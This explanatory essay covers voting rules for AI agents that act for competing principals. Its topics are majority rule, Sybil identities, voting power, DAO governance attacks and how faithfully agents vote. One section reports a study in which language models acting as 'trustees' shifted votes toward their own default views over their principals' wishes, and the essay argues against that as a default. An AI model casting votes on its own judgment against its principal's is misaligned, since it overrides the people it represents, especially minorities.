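# Collective decision rules for AI agents that protect minority principals

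## Agents, principals and the permanent minority

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model connected to tools, that acts, negotiates or votes for someone else. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When the agents of many principals share a resource, such as a computing budget, a building's heating or a common treasury, the principals need a way to make decisions that bind all of them, including those who disagree. Majority voting is the usual method, but if the same principals make up the majority on issue after issue, the rest lose every time and are a permanent minority. States, international bodies and token-holders' organisations have tried many remedies, including vetoes, supermajorities, guaranteed offices and federalism. Nearly all the evidence on how these remedies work comes from votes by people, not agents.

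A decision rule is the procedure that turns votes or other inputs into a binding collective decision. List's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard mathematical form for a choice between two alternatives. Each of n individuals votes +1 for the first alternative or −1 for the second. A complete set of votes is a profile, and the rule is a function that maps every profile to the first alternative, the second, or a tie. Majority rule adds up the votes and takes the sign of the sum. Weighted majority rule first multiplies each vote by that voter's weight. A dictatorship copies the vote of one fixed individual.

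Besides the function, a working collective needs rules for who can vote and who can make proposals, and a default outcome that applies if no decision is reached. The default may be the status quo, meaning the arrangement in force before the proposal, but it can also be something else. If a budget lapses at midnight, for example, everyone is left with nothing unless the parties agree on a new one.

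Constitutional rules govern how later decisions are made. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, takes the term from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who distinguished choosing rules from making choices within them. Anthropic also uses the term in Constitutional AI, its method for training a single model, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. A constitution for many agents instead binds all of them while they run, whoever built them.

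### One goal or many

Much research on groups of agents concerns teams that work for one principal on one task. Disagreements within such a team are about facts or methods, and there is a good argument for settling them by majority vote. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, the majority is right more often than any single voter. If three such agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. The principal gets a better answer and has no stake in which agent is outvoted.

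None of this carries over when the agents serve different principals who want different things. A vote then decides who gets what, and when an agent is outvoted, its principal bears the loss. Ghoroghi says that the agents now being deployed in buildings "do not form a team", and that nobody can assume they share a measure of success.

This second situation already exists in a few places, mostly on trial:

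- Shared computing budgets: Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave between 4 and 16 simulated researchers an agent each and one overnight budget too small for all their jobs.
- Buildings: Ghoroghi proposes runtime rules for agents that act for occupants, owners, operators and regulators, with a digital model of the building checking each collective decision before it takes effect.
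- Shareholder voting: Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, relay a press report that JPMorgan Chase's asset-management unit will use an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, to manage its US votes and to advise portfolio managers, with data on more than 3,000 annual meetings.
- Simulated legislatures: in a Stanford class that Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes, thirty students' agents bargained over three contested shareholder proposals and voted on them.
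- Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members usually vote by token holding and whose software carries out the result: Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* presents agents with openly declared biases that read proposals and cast votes.
- Deliberation: on the public platform Habermolt, as its builders Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, explain, an agent interviews its user and then proposes and ranks consensus statements alongside other users' agents.

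Of these, only Proxy IQ is used in ordinary business, and its recommendations still go to people. The others are experiments, prototypes or plans. They show that agents with different principals do take part in shared decisions, but they are too short or too artificial to show what happens to a principal who keeps losing for years.

### What majority rule guarantees

The strongest formal case for majority rule is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that for a choice between two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that meets certain conditions. In List's statement there are four:

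- Universal domain: the rule yields a decision for every possible profile of votes.
- Anonymity: if voters trade votes among themselves, the decision stays the same, so it does not matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the decision switches too, so neither alternative starts with an advantage.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an alternative and nobody moves away from it, the decision does not turn against it, and a tie breaks in its favour.

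May also allowed voters to be indifferent. In his original set-up, as Hansen (2009) describes it, an indifferent voter counts as 0, and an alternative wins if it has more supporters than opponents.

In the theorem, anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side can affect the decision. If the numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them unchanged but must reverse the decision, so the decision has to be a tie. If one indifferent voter then supports an alternative, positive responsiveness makes that alternative win, and additional supporters cannot undo the win. The alternative with more votes therefore always wins, which is majority rule.

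Any different rule for a two-way choice must therefore give up one of the conditions, and List identifies which. Unequal weights break anonymity. Requiring two thirds for change, with the existing arrangement as the default, breaks neutrality. Requiring two thirds for either alternative, and choosing neither otherwise, breaks positive responsiveness. Some writers treat any such breach as a defect, but Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* replies that a breach of neutrality only has to be justified, and that there are often good justifications, such as a suspicion that organised interests push spending bills through too easily. This seems right, because May's theorem identifies what a protective device gives up but not whether the protection is worth it.

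The theorem also offers a permanent minority very little protection. All four conditions apply to each decision separately, without regard to earlier votes, and none accounts for how much a voter stands to lose. Anonymity guarantees that the result would stand if a member of the majority and a member of the minority exchanged votes, but that doesn't help someone who holds the losing view on every issue. Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) makes the related argument that strict majority rule satisfies formal conditions of equality yet leaves members of a persistent minority unequal in power, because those conditions ignore the power that comes from numbers.

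Two other arguments for majority rule also fail when there is a permanent minority. The Rae-Taylor theorem establishes that majority rule gives each voter the best chance of getting the preferred outcome, provided that each is equally likely to favour either alternative. Buchanan and Tullock argued that self-interested people would agree on a rule fairly close to majority rule, to balance the harm that others' decisions might do them against the burden of prolonged haggling. The *Democracy* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this agreement presupposes that people are unsure of their long-term position and do not fall into groups with strongly opposed interests. The first condition fails for members of a permanent minority, who know their position quite well.

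The same entry distinguishes this problem from majority tyranny. A majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well by its own standards, and the minority may still lose every vote because it never shares those standards. So the problem remains even if the majority means well or its agents behave well.

### A running example

In this example, 100 principals have one vote each, cast by their agents. Group A has 60 members, group B has 30 and group C has 10. The agents vote yes or no on ten proposals separately. If a proposal fails, the status quo continues, which counts as 0 for everyone. Every member of A gains 1 from each proposal that passes. Every member of B loses 1 each on seven of the proposals and 3 each on the other three, if they pass. C is indifferent and abstains.

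| Proposals | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with ordinary stakes | +420 | −210 | 0 | +210 |
| Three with high stakes for B | +180 | −270 | 0 | −90 |
| All ten | +600 | −480 | 0 | +120 |

Majority rule passes all ten by 60 votes to 30. The total is 600 − 210 − 270 = 120, with each member of A ahead by 10 and each member of B behind by 16. B cannot win these votes, because even with all of C on its side it would have 40 votes against 60. In many legislatures, a group that loses one vote can win a later one by joining a different coalition, but B does not have that option.

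Passing only the seven ordinary proposals would give 210. Majority rule is therefore bad for B and also lowers the total, since on the other three proposals A's gain of 60 is smaller than B's loss of 90. List reports a general result of Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, when stakes differ, weighted majority rule maximises the total if each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. Under this rule, the seven proposals pass by 60 to 30 and the other three fail by 90 to 60. But someone has to know the stakes, and a principal who expects extra weight for strong feelings has a reason to overstate them.

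The outcome with the better total is not the best one for the minority, because it still leaves each member of B worse off by 7 than if nothing had passed. Adding the numbers also assumes that one unit is worth the same to everybody. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, held that such comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. The comparisons are easier to accept when the stakes are computing tokens or money, though a thousand tokens may well matter more to a small laboratory than to a large one.

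### Four tests for a protective device

The first test, protection, is how much a device reduces the permanent minority's losses, especially where it has the most to lose. In the example, B loses a total of 480 under majority rule, 210 if only the seven proposals pass, and nothing if all ten fail.

A device that scores well on protection can do badly on gridlock cost, the value the group forgoes when changes that would benefit it as a whole do not pass. If B could block everything and did, the total would be 0, compared with 120 under plain majority rule and 210 at best. Judged by the total, an indiscriminate veto would be worse for this group than leaving the minority unprotected.

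A collective is stable if its principals keep accepting its decisions and stay in it. Protecting minorities is often thought to make it more stable. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) discuss the political scientist Barry Weingast's version of this argument, which is that unrestrained majorities raise the stakes of losing, so a minority with enough power may overturn the system. Chilean landowners helped to do this when they backed the 1973 coup. Levitsky and Ziblatt doubt that the trade-off between majority rule and stability is so stark. Opponents of wider suffrage in Britain in 1867, and of curbing the House of Lords in 1911, also predicted ruin, which did not follow. Principals of AI agents are more likely to leave than to overturn the system, and how much their leaving matters depends on what they would take with them.

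Capture risk is the danger that a few participants will use a device for their own ends, against its purpose. Levitsky and Ziblatt point out that limits on majorities have often benefited people who were already powerful. In Chile's first election after the transition of 1989, a centre-left coalition won 55 per cent of the vote and 22 of the 39 elected Senate seats, but nine senators appointed by the outgoing regime gave the majority to its conservative allies. Levitsky and Ziblatt conclude that basic rights and the democratic process need protection from majorities, while ordinary legislation does not. That line is harder to draw for agents because their collective decisions are mostly ordinary ones about who gets how much of something, and three such decisions out of ten can hurt a minority more than the other seven together.

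### How agents differ from citizens

Experience with human voters applies only partly to agents. Unlike a citizen, an agent is easy to copy. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a rule giving each agent an equal share gives a party that runs m of N agents a share of m/N. Agents of different principals may also run on the same or similar models and so respond alike where people would vary. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found this pattern in a traffic experiment.

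Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for humans to oversee in real time. They cite the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" as a warning of the dangers of fast automated trading. Many human safeguards depend on delay, such as a second reading, an appeal or the next election. A minority of principals could lose a hundred votes before anyone looked at the log. But speed might also reduce the time and effort of bargaining, which were Buchanan and Tullock's reason for not insisting on unanimity. Any such saving is uncertain, since many agents in Paliskara and colleagues' larger teams never acted. Quick bargaining would also favour some principals over others because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, more capable agents tend to get better deals for their users.

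Finally, agents may have no standing of their own. The research paper *Habermolt* (2026) takes this view of its platform, where only the users' perspectives count and the agents hold none. Whether some AI systems might have interests that matter for their own sake is unsettled, but on this view an outvoted agent has lost nothing, so losses have to be counted by principal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a persistent minority suffers a public denial of equality, but that argument is about persons, and many principals will be companies, funds or laboratories. If one of these loses ten votes in a row, the case for protecting it has to rest on what it lost, on the people behind it, and on whether the others need it to stay.

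## Allotting votes by principal, by agent or by stake

The running example gave one vote to each of 100 principals. This requires telling the principals apart, which is hard online because a server can count accounts but not the people or companies behind them. A collective can instead give one vote to each registered agent, or to each unit of stake, such as a token or a dollar paid into a common budget. The choice between these methods determines which principals are in the minority.

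### One vote per agent

Giving each agent one vote is the easiest method to run, since nobody has to find out who controls the agents, but it is also the easiest to abuse. If 99 principals register one agent each and another principal registers 100, that principal holds 100 of the 199 votes and wins every majority vote, even when all the others vote against it. The extra agents are Sybil identities, registrations that one party controls but the collective counts as separate participants.

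*Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* proves that any allocation that ignores who controls each agent lets a party bring its share as close to 100% as it is willing to pay for by registering more agents. The theorem is about turns to act, but it also applies to one vote per agent, which is the same kind of equal share.

A permanent minority could also gain votes by copying agents. Group B loses every vote in the running example by 60 to 30, but if one member of B registered 31 more agents, B would win by 61 to 60. Members of A can do the same, and after a few rounds whoever buys the most agents controls the vote, so copying does not reliably protect a minority.

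Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a similar problem in their 2021 essay *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, about AI systems that might one day hold political rights. If anyone can copy such a mind in minutes and every mind gets an equal vote, whoever makes the most copies controls elections. A society would then have to limit copying or make copies share a vote. Sharing a vote is the natural choice for agents that vote on behalf of principals, because copying an agent adds no person or organisation whose interests need counting.

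Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew wide attention in early 2026. The cloud-security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Its *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so a short program could have added millions more.

Most of the 1.5 million registered agents did not post or comment during the data collection for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). Only about 185,000 did, though the rest could still vote. The count of 17,000 people may also be too high. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found 18,651 X accounts that owned agents, and 30.9% of them had no followers, which suggests that people created many of the accounts just to own agents. Of 22,020 early agents, 31% belonged to batches of three or more with the same base name,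 the largest with 167 members. Moltbook's agents voted on posts and not on anything binding, so the case is evidence that identities are easy to create, but not that anyone has used them to capture a decision.

### Voting rules that withstand false names

Computer scientists call a voting rule false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting additional votes under other names. Such rules exist and could remove the need to check voters' identities, but they are nearly useless for making decisions.

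Suppose there are two options, A and B, and let P(x, y) be the probability that the rule picks A when x votes favour A and y votes favour B.

- Voting must never hurt the voter, so one more vote for A cannot lower P.
- A voter who has already cast one vote for A must not gain from a second, so once x is at least 1, one more vote for A cannot raise P either.
- P therefore stays the same however many votes A has beyond the first, and the same holds for B.
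- If both options have at least one vote, P(x, y) must then equal P(1, 1), and a rule that treats the options alike has to set that to one half.

So the best such rule picks an option if it has every vote and otherwise flips a coin. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) notes that even a 100 to 1 vote ends in a coin flip. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) characterises all rules of this kind for any number of alternatives. Each rule sometimes picks an alternative at random, regardless of the votes. The rest of the time, it draws two alternatives at random and applies the same test to that pair.

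This is oddly generous to minorities. In the running example, each of the ten proposals would pass with probability one half, which cuts B's expected loss from 480 to 240 but also cuts the expected total from 120 to 60. Few collectives would accept that reduction, or give the same protection to a single member who objected to everything.

Wagman and Conitzer partly solve this problem by making extra votes costly. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a voter and each vote after the first costs c. If both sides have votes, the best rule picks the leading option with probability 1/2 + c × (its lead), up to 1. With c = 0.15, a vote of 3 to 2 gives the leader a 65% chance, and a lead of four guarantees a win. Leads usually grow with the electorate, so in large electorates the rule almost always agrees with an honest majority vote.

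This works poorly for agents for two reasons. First, the cost c is relative to what is at stake. If another identity costs $10 and the decision is worth $1 million to its principal, c is 0.00001, and the rule is sure to choose an option only if it leads by at least 50,000 votes. Second, voters can pool the expense. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best rule that is safe against coalitions that share costs. When c = 0.1 and each voter favours A with a probability between one third and two thirds, that rule contradicts the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. Principals in a majority or minority bloc have a common interest, so they would find such pooling easy to arrange.

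### Favouring the status quo

Another approach is to tolerate some fake voters, or Sybils, but prevent them from changing anything on their own. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) designed rules for communities in which the share of Sybils is bounded. They want a rule to be safe, meaning that Sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of most honest voters, and live, meaning that honest voters can still change it when the Sybils object.

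The abstract of an earlier version, *Reality-aware Sybil-Resilient Voting*, gives the threshold for change as a simple majority plus half the share of Sybils. If a fraction s of all votes is fake, a proposal that most honest voters oppose can get at most (1 − s)/2 of the votes from honest supporters and s from the Sybils, for a total of 1/2 + s/2. Any proposal that gets more than this must therefore have the support of an honest majority. But if the Sybils vote against change, a proposal can get at most 1 − s of the votes, and once s reaches one third, even a unanimous honest vote cannot pass it. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports the same limit of one third.

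| Sybil share of votes | Votes needed for change (more than) | Honest voters needed if all Sybils object (more than) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |

The last column shows the drawback, blocked change, which rises steeply with the share of Sybils. At 20% Sybils, a quarter of the honest voters can join with the Sybil accounts to stop a reform that the other three quarters support.

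Sybils gain influence when honest voters abstain. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, give an example with two Sybils who vote for change and three honest voters who prefer the status quo. If two of the honest voters abstain, change wins by 2 to 1. They propose adding virtual votes for the status quo, and two of these would defeat change by 3 to 2. They prove that no rule achieves a better trade-off between safety and liveness when any honest voters might be absent. Low turnout is normal online, and they cite a participatory budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. Agents might vote more often, since voting takes them almost no effort.

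These rules are meant to protect an honest majority from fakes, and they don't stop that majority from outvoting a minority. In the running example, a collective that allows for 20% Sybils would require 60% of the votes cast. Group A has 60 of 90, or two thirds, so it still passes all ten proposals. A later section covers thresholds chosen to protect minorities. These rules also require an estimate of s. If each of Moltbook's 17,000 owners had one honest agent and the rest of the agents were Sybils, s would be about 99%, and none of these rules could help.

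### Tying votes to principals

That leaves the direct solution, which is to find out who controls each agent. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* describes two ways to do this fairly once the controllers are known. A system can give each principal a fixed quota, however many agents it runs, or it can give each of a principal's m agents a weight of 1/m, so that together they count as one. Under either rule, a principal gains no voting power by registering more agents. Both rules need a reliable record of which principal controls each agent, and making that record is the hard part.

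In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that a network of agents may need identity registries, and that it should be possible to identify who is responsible for each agent. They also note that agent identities are transient. An agent may exist for only one task, so an electoral roll of agents would quickly go out of date. It makes more sense to enrol principals and let each name an agent to vote for them.

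For principals who are individual people, the best-known proposal is the personhood credential, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out in a 2024 paper. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can use it to prove to a website that a real and distinct person is behind an account without revealing who that person is. The cryptography produces a different pseudonym for each website, so websites cannot combine their records to track the holder.

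Most of the loss of privacy happens when credentials are issued, because the issuer must make sure that nobody enrols twice. Issuers can check identity documents, but only for people who have them. Biometrics cover more people but are more intrusive. In March 2024 Spain's data-protection authority ordered Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to issue its credentials, to stop collecting data in the country. A public register of which agent votes for whom would create another problem, because a majority could see exactly who keeps opposing it.

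People without identity papers, a suitable phone or a nearby enrolment office lose their vote. They may well be a minority already, and a voting rule that protects minorities does not help anyone who is not registered to vote. A collective could reach more people by accepting credentials from several issuers, but one person could then hold several credentials, which would partly bring back the Sybil problem.

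A credential also establishes only that a person exists, and cannot prevent that person from renting it out. Many principals of AI agents will be companies, for which personhood is the wrong test, since a company can set up twenty subsidiaries for a modest fee. A registry for organisations would have to trace who ultimately owns them, as banks try to do with mixed success. Open platforms are the hard cases, but for a closed group, such as the tenants of a building or the laboratories that share a computing cluster, a list of contracts is probably enough.

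### Weight is not power

Even with a perfect register, one vote per principal may look wrong if one principal is a household and another is a hospital. Larger principals could get more votes, but a voter's weight can be very different from its power, which is the chance that its vote changes the result.

The classic example is the Council of the European Economic Community, where ministers of the six member states voted from 1958. France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg seemed overrepresented, with a quarter of West Germany's votes and less than a hundredth of its population.

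Luxembourg's vote could never decide the outcome under this rule. It would have mattered only if a proposal's other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because all the other weights were even.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a general measure of voting power in 1965. For each voter, it counts the combinations of yes and no votes by the others that would let that voter's choice decide the result. With six members, the other five can vote in 32 combinations.

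| Member | Weight | Share of weight | Decisive cases out of 32 | Share of all decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

The treaty still gave Luxembourg influence over some decisions. A qualified majority needed only 12 votes to pass a proposal from the European Commission. Other decisions by qualified majority also needed the support of at least four states, and Luxembourg could be the fourth, alongside the three large ones. Like every other member, it could also block any decision that required unanimity.

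The running example behaves similarly if each group votes as a bloc. With a quota of 51, A wins alone and B's 30 votes have no power. With a quota of 61, A needs one partner, so B and C have equal power although B is three times as large. With a quota of 71, A can no longer win with only C's 10 votes added to its own, and C has no power. Anyone who designs weights for agents should run this count before adopting them, because a small principal can easily end up with no voting power, as Luxembourg did, without anyone intending it.

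Banzhaf's count treats every division of the other voters as equally likely, so it measures the power a voter has under the rules before anyone knows what the others want. A permanent minority faces the same opponents every time, so its real chance of winning can be far below its index.

### Penrose's square root

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, showed in 1946 that members of large groups get too much influence when each group's delegate has power in proportion to the group's size.

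When a group of n people decides by majority how its delegate will vote, one member's vote matters only if the others split evenly. If each member votes yes or no independently with equal probability, the chance of an even split is approximately √(2/(πn)). That is about 8% in a group of 100 and 4% in a group of 400, so quadrupling the group's size only halves each member's chance. A member's influence on the final decision is this chance multiplied by the chance that the delegate is decisive in the council. For everyone to have equal influence, the delegate's chance of being decisive must be proportional to √n, so the delegate of 400 people should be decisive twice as often as the delegate of 100. In a large council where no delegate dominates, voting weights proportional to √n come close to achieving this.

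If the groups in the running example each sent one delegate, square-root weights would be about 7.7 for A, 5.5 for B and 3.2 for C. B and C together could then outvote A by 8.6 to 7.7, which they could never do with one vote per principal. But if C abstains, A still wins by 7.7 to 5.5, so the weights only give B a reason to seek C's support.

The argument assumes that people in a group form their views independently. If 400 people always agree, their delegate represents all 400 of them, rather than the small margin left after opposing votes cancel, and weights proportional to n are easier to defend. Members of a permanent majority do tend to agree. Agents that run on the same model may also vote alike for reasons unrelated to their principals, which the next section discusses.

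Square-root weights have a second weakness online, because they reward groups for splitting. A group of 400 has weight 20, but if it registers as four groups of 100, each has weight 10 and their total is 40. Square-root weighting therefore needs a register of principals even more than equal voting does. Quadratic voting, covered in a later section, has the same flaw.

### One vote per unit of stake

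Most DAOs give one vote to each token. Holders gain nothing by splitting their tokens among Sybil identities, since 1,000 tokens carry 1,000 votes whether they sit in one account or fifty. The DAO therefore doesn't need to verify who its voters are, and people with more to lose have more influence over its decisions.

In practice a few holders usually dominate. Han, Lee and Li (2025) report in *A Review of DAO Governance* that the three largest addresses hold more than 67% of the voting power in the average DAO. Nearly all the members of such a DAO can be outvoted every time, even if they agree with each other on everything. Turnout is also low. About 24% of token holders take part in a typical vote held off the blockchain, where voting is free, and about 11% in one held on the blockchain, where voters may have to pay a fee. The true rates are probably a little higher, because people with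 several addresses may vote from only one.

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, by the same researchers (Han, Lee and Li, 2026), models a large holder, or whale, who can profit from a proposal that hurts the platform. The whale weighs this profit against the price of buying enough votes and the fall in the value of its own tokens. The paper compares the model with data on 570 DAOs from 2020 to 2024. When voting power is more concentrated by one standard deviation, the assets that users deposit grow 3.9 percentage points more slowly the following week.

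Growth is lowest when the whale holds a middling share, enough to swing votes cheaply but not enough to bear most of the harm. The evidence is correlational but fairly careful, since the pattern holds when the researchers use free distributions of tokens to predict concentration. Deposits are also a rough measure of what small holders lose, because a platform can grow while every vote goes against them.

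A large holder can also gain votes by buying tokens, borrowing them against collateral or paying other holders to vote its way. Researchers have designed a "dark DAO", a program that collects tokens from willing sellers, votes with those tokens and pays the sellers a fee, although Han and colleagues knew of none in operation when they wrote their review. Ordinary voting by stake relies on voters having to live with the result, and two episodes show what happens when they don't.

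Beanstalk was a DAO that issued a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady price. Under its emergency procedure, a proposal could be carried out after 24 hours if two thirds of the voting power supported it. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which required no collateral because it had to be repaid within the same transaction. The attacker used the money to buy enough voting power to pass a proposal that transferred the DAO's assets to the attacker, then repaid the loan.

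Sources differ on the losses and on the attacker's share of the vote. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, gives damage of about $182 million and a profit of around $76 million for the attacker. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' statement, puts the theft at about $77 million of users' assets. That figure excludes Beanstalk's own tokens, which presumably make up most of the difference. Han and colleagues' review gives the attacker's share of the vote as 67%, while *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) gives 80%.

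The supermajority requirement did not stop the attack, since someone who can borrow enough to buy half the votes can usually borrow enough to buy two thirds. The delay did not help either, because it applied to the proposal and not to the votes. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* explains that new tokens could vote at once, without any holding period. This allowed someone with no lasting interest in Beanstalk to be its largest voter for the few seconds that mattered.

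Compound, a lending platform, had a slower and more ambiguous case in 2024. A group around a large token holder known by the pseudonym Humpy wanted the DAO to invest 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million and making up 5% of the treasury, in a product that the group ran. An attempt on 15 July failed by 578,660 votes to 118,530, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). Nine days later the group tried again with proposal 289, which passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024).

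Support grew enough between the two ballots to pass the proposal, even though the vote against it also rose by about 55,000. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) traced the support to 29 addresses, none of which had taken part in Compound's governance before. Humpy had borrowed 118,089 COMP through Compound's lending service. The proposal won by 48,555 votes, so if all the borrowed tokens were used to vote in favour, it would have failed without them.

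Whether this was an attack is debatable. Humpy's group bought many of its tokens on the open market and followed the rules, and Humpy said the contract's restrictions made it impossible to divert the funds. Critics replied that only the group could withdraw the money. A person Humpy had named as a co-signatory, who had not known about the vote, called the group "self-serving but good actors".

The capture was not completed. The two sides settled two days after the vote, according to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024). The group gave up the proposal, which Tally lists as cancelled. In return, Compound's side offered a scheme, still subject to a vote, that would pay 30% of each year's new reserves to holders who lock up their COMP. The other holders kept their treasury through bargaining rather than any protection in the rules. Nobody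 at Compound had the power to veto a proposal that had passed, and *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* counts seven other DAOs that are open to the same approach.

A holding period before new tokens can vote would have stopped the Beanstalk attack, but it would probably only have slowed Humpy, who could have waited. Longer commitments seem to be more effective. Han and colleagues found that deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in DAOs that give extra votes to holders who lock up their tokens, although DAOs that choose this system may also differ in other ways. A lock-up exposes large holders to the consequences of their votes, but it does not help small holders win a vote, and it makes it harder for them to sell and leave, which is often their only protection.

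Unlike most DAOs, agents that share a building or a computing budget can use stakes that aren't tradable. If votes follow each principal's contribution and nobody can transfer them, nobody can borrow voting power. A principal could still pay another to instruct its agent differently, and agents that negotiate all day could easily arrange such deals. A ban on selling votes would be hard to enforce between agents that are allowed to bargain about everything else.

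## Whether agents vote as their principals would

A vote protects a principal only if the agent casts it as the principal would. Suppose 36 of 100 principals oppose a proposal that needs at least two thirds of all 100 votes to pass. If every agent votes as its principal would, the proposal gets 64 votes and fails. But if three of the objectors' agents vote for it, it passes 67 to 33.

Mistakes on the other side can cancel these out. If every agent had the same 15% chance of voting wrongly, the expected number of yes votes would fall from 64 to about 60, because the larger side would lose more votes than it gained, and the proposal would almost always fail. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a safeguard will hold. That depends on whether the agents of the people it should protect tend to err in the same direction.

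### Errors that fall on one group

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, predict how 10,912 survey respondents voted in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. For each respondent, the models received a profile of the voter's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, and named a candidate. In the 2020 data, both models were right about roughly 85% of voters, and their totals missed the Democratic share by 3.1 and 1.4 points.

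The errors for particular groups were much larger. For 2020, Claude underestimated the Democratic share by 10.6 points among men and 10.8 points among voters with at most a high-school education. Both models overestimated it by almost 14 points among Native Americans, though that group had only 89 respondents. The errors by race varied between elections, but both models underestimated Democratic support among men and less educated voters in all three. In a minority of 36, an 11-point error amounts to about four votes, as in the example above.

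Most of the corrections that Qi and colleagues tried did not help:

- Asking five times and taking the majority answer changed almost nothing, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters.
- An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community doubled Claude's largest racial error in 2020, from 12.4 to 25.8 points.
- Adjusting Llama's internal activations moved every group towards the Democratic candidate.
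- A prompt that handled individual and community factors separately reduced Llama's errors in 2012 and 2016, but only by removing a general Republican lean.

Withholding information worked better, but designers can't assume that hiding every sensitive characteristic will make votes fairer. Leaving gender out of the profile cut the largest gender error by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama. Leaving out education cut Claude's largest education error by 64% but made no significant difference for Llama. Leaving out race raised the average racial error by about 40% for both models, and Claude's estimate for Black voters went from nearly exact to 18.5 points too low.

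These models guessed votes from demographic profiles, without instructions from the voters. An agent with instructions should do better. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which long interviews made predictions of people's survey answers more accurate and less biased. But many principals will tell their agents very little. When the fund manager Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy in a pilot, 2% of those eligible opted in.

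Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose that a model estimate the probability that each investor would support a proposal, and that the fund add up these estimates, weighted by investment. They leave open whether to round each estimate to a yes or a no first. Rounding can remove a minority's votes from the total. If each of 36 people has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal, the unrounded estimates give about 22 votes for and 14 against, while rounding gives 36 for and none against. Qi and colleagues found that avoiding rounding changed group errors by at most 1.5 points, but only because their models gave nearly the same answer on every run.

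### Stated wishes or long-term interests

An agent can also depart from its principal's wishes by design. In political theory, a delegate is a representative who follows constituents' wishes, and a trustee is one who judges what is best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 100 invented American voters and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As a delegate, the model predicted the voter's choice. As a trustee, it scored how each outcome would affect the voter in the short and long term, then voted according to the weighted total.

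On contested issues, votes moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave without any voter profile, when the model acted as a trustee weighting the long term rather than as a delegate. Agreement with the default rose from 19% under a delegate to 62% under a trustee for Republican profiles, and from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000. For Democratic profiles it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

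On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, the same change moved Republican profiles from 68% to 87% agreement with the experts, and some principals may want a trustee for that reason. But a blocking vote is supposed to let a minority decide for itself what harms it, so a trustee seems the wrong default for an agent that casts one. The voters in this experiment were synthetic and the models are now old, so the exact percentages may not hold for real voters or newer models.

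### Influence in discussion

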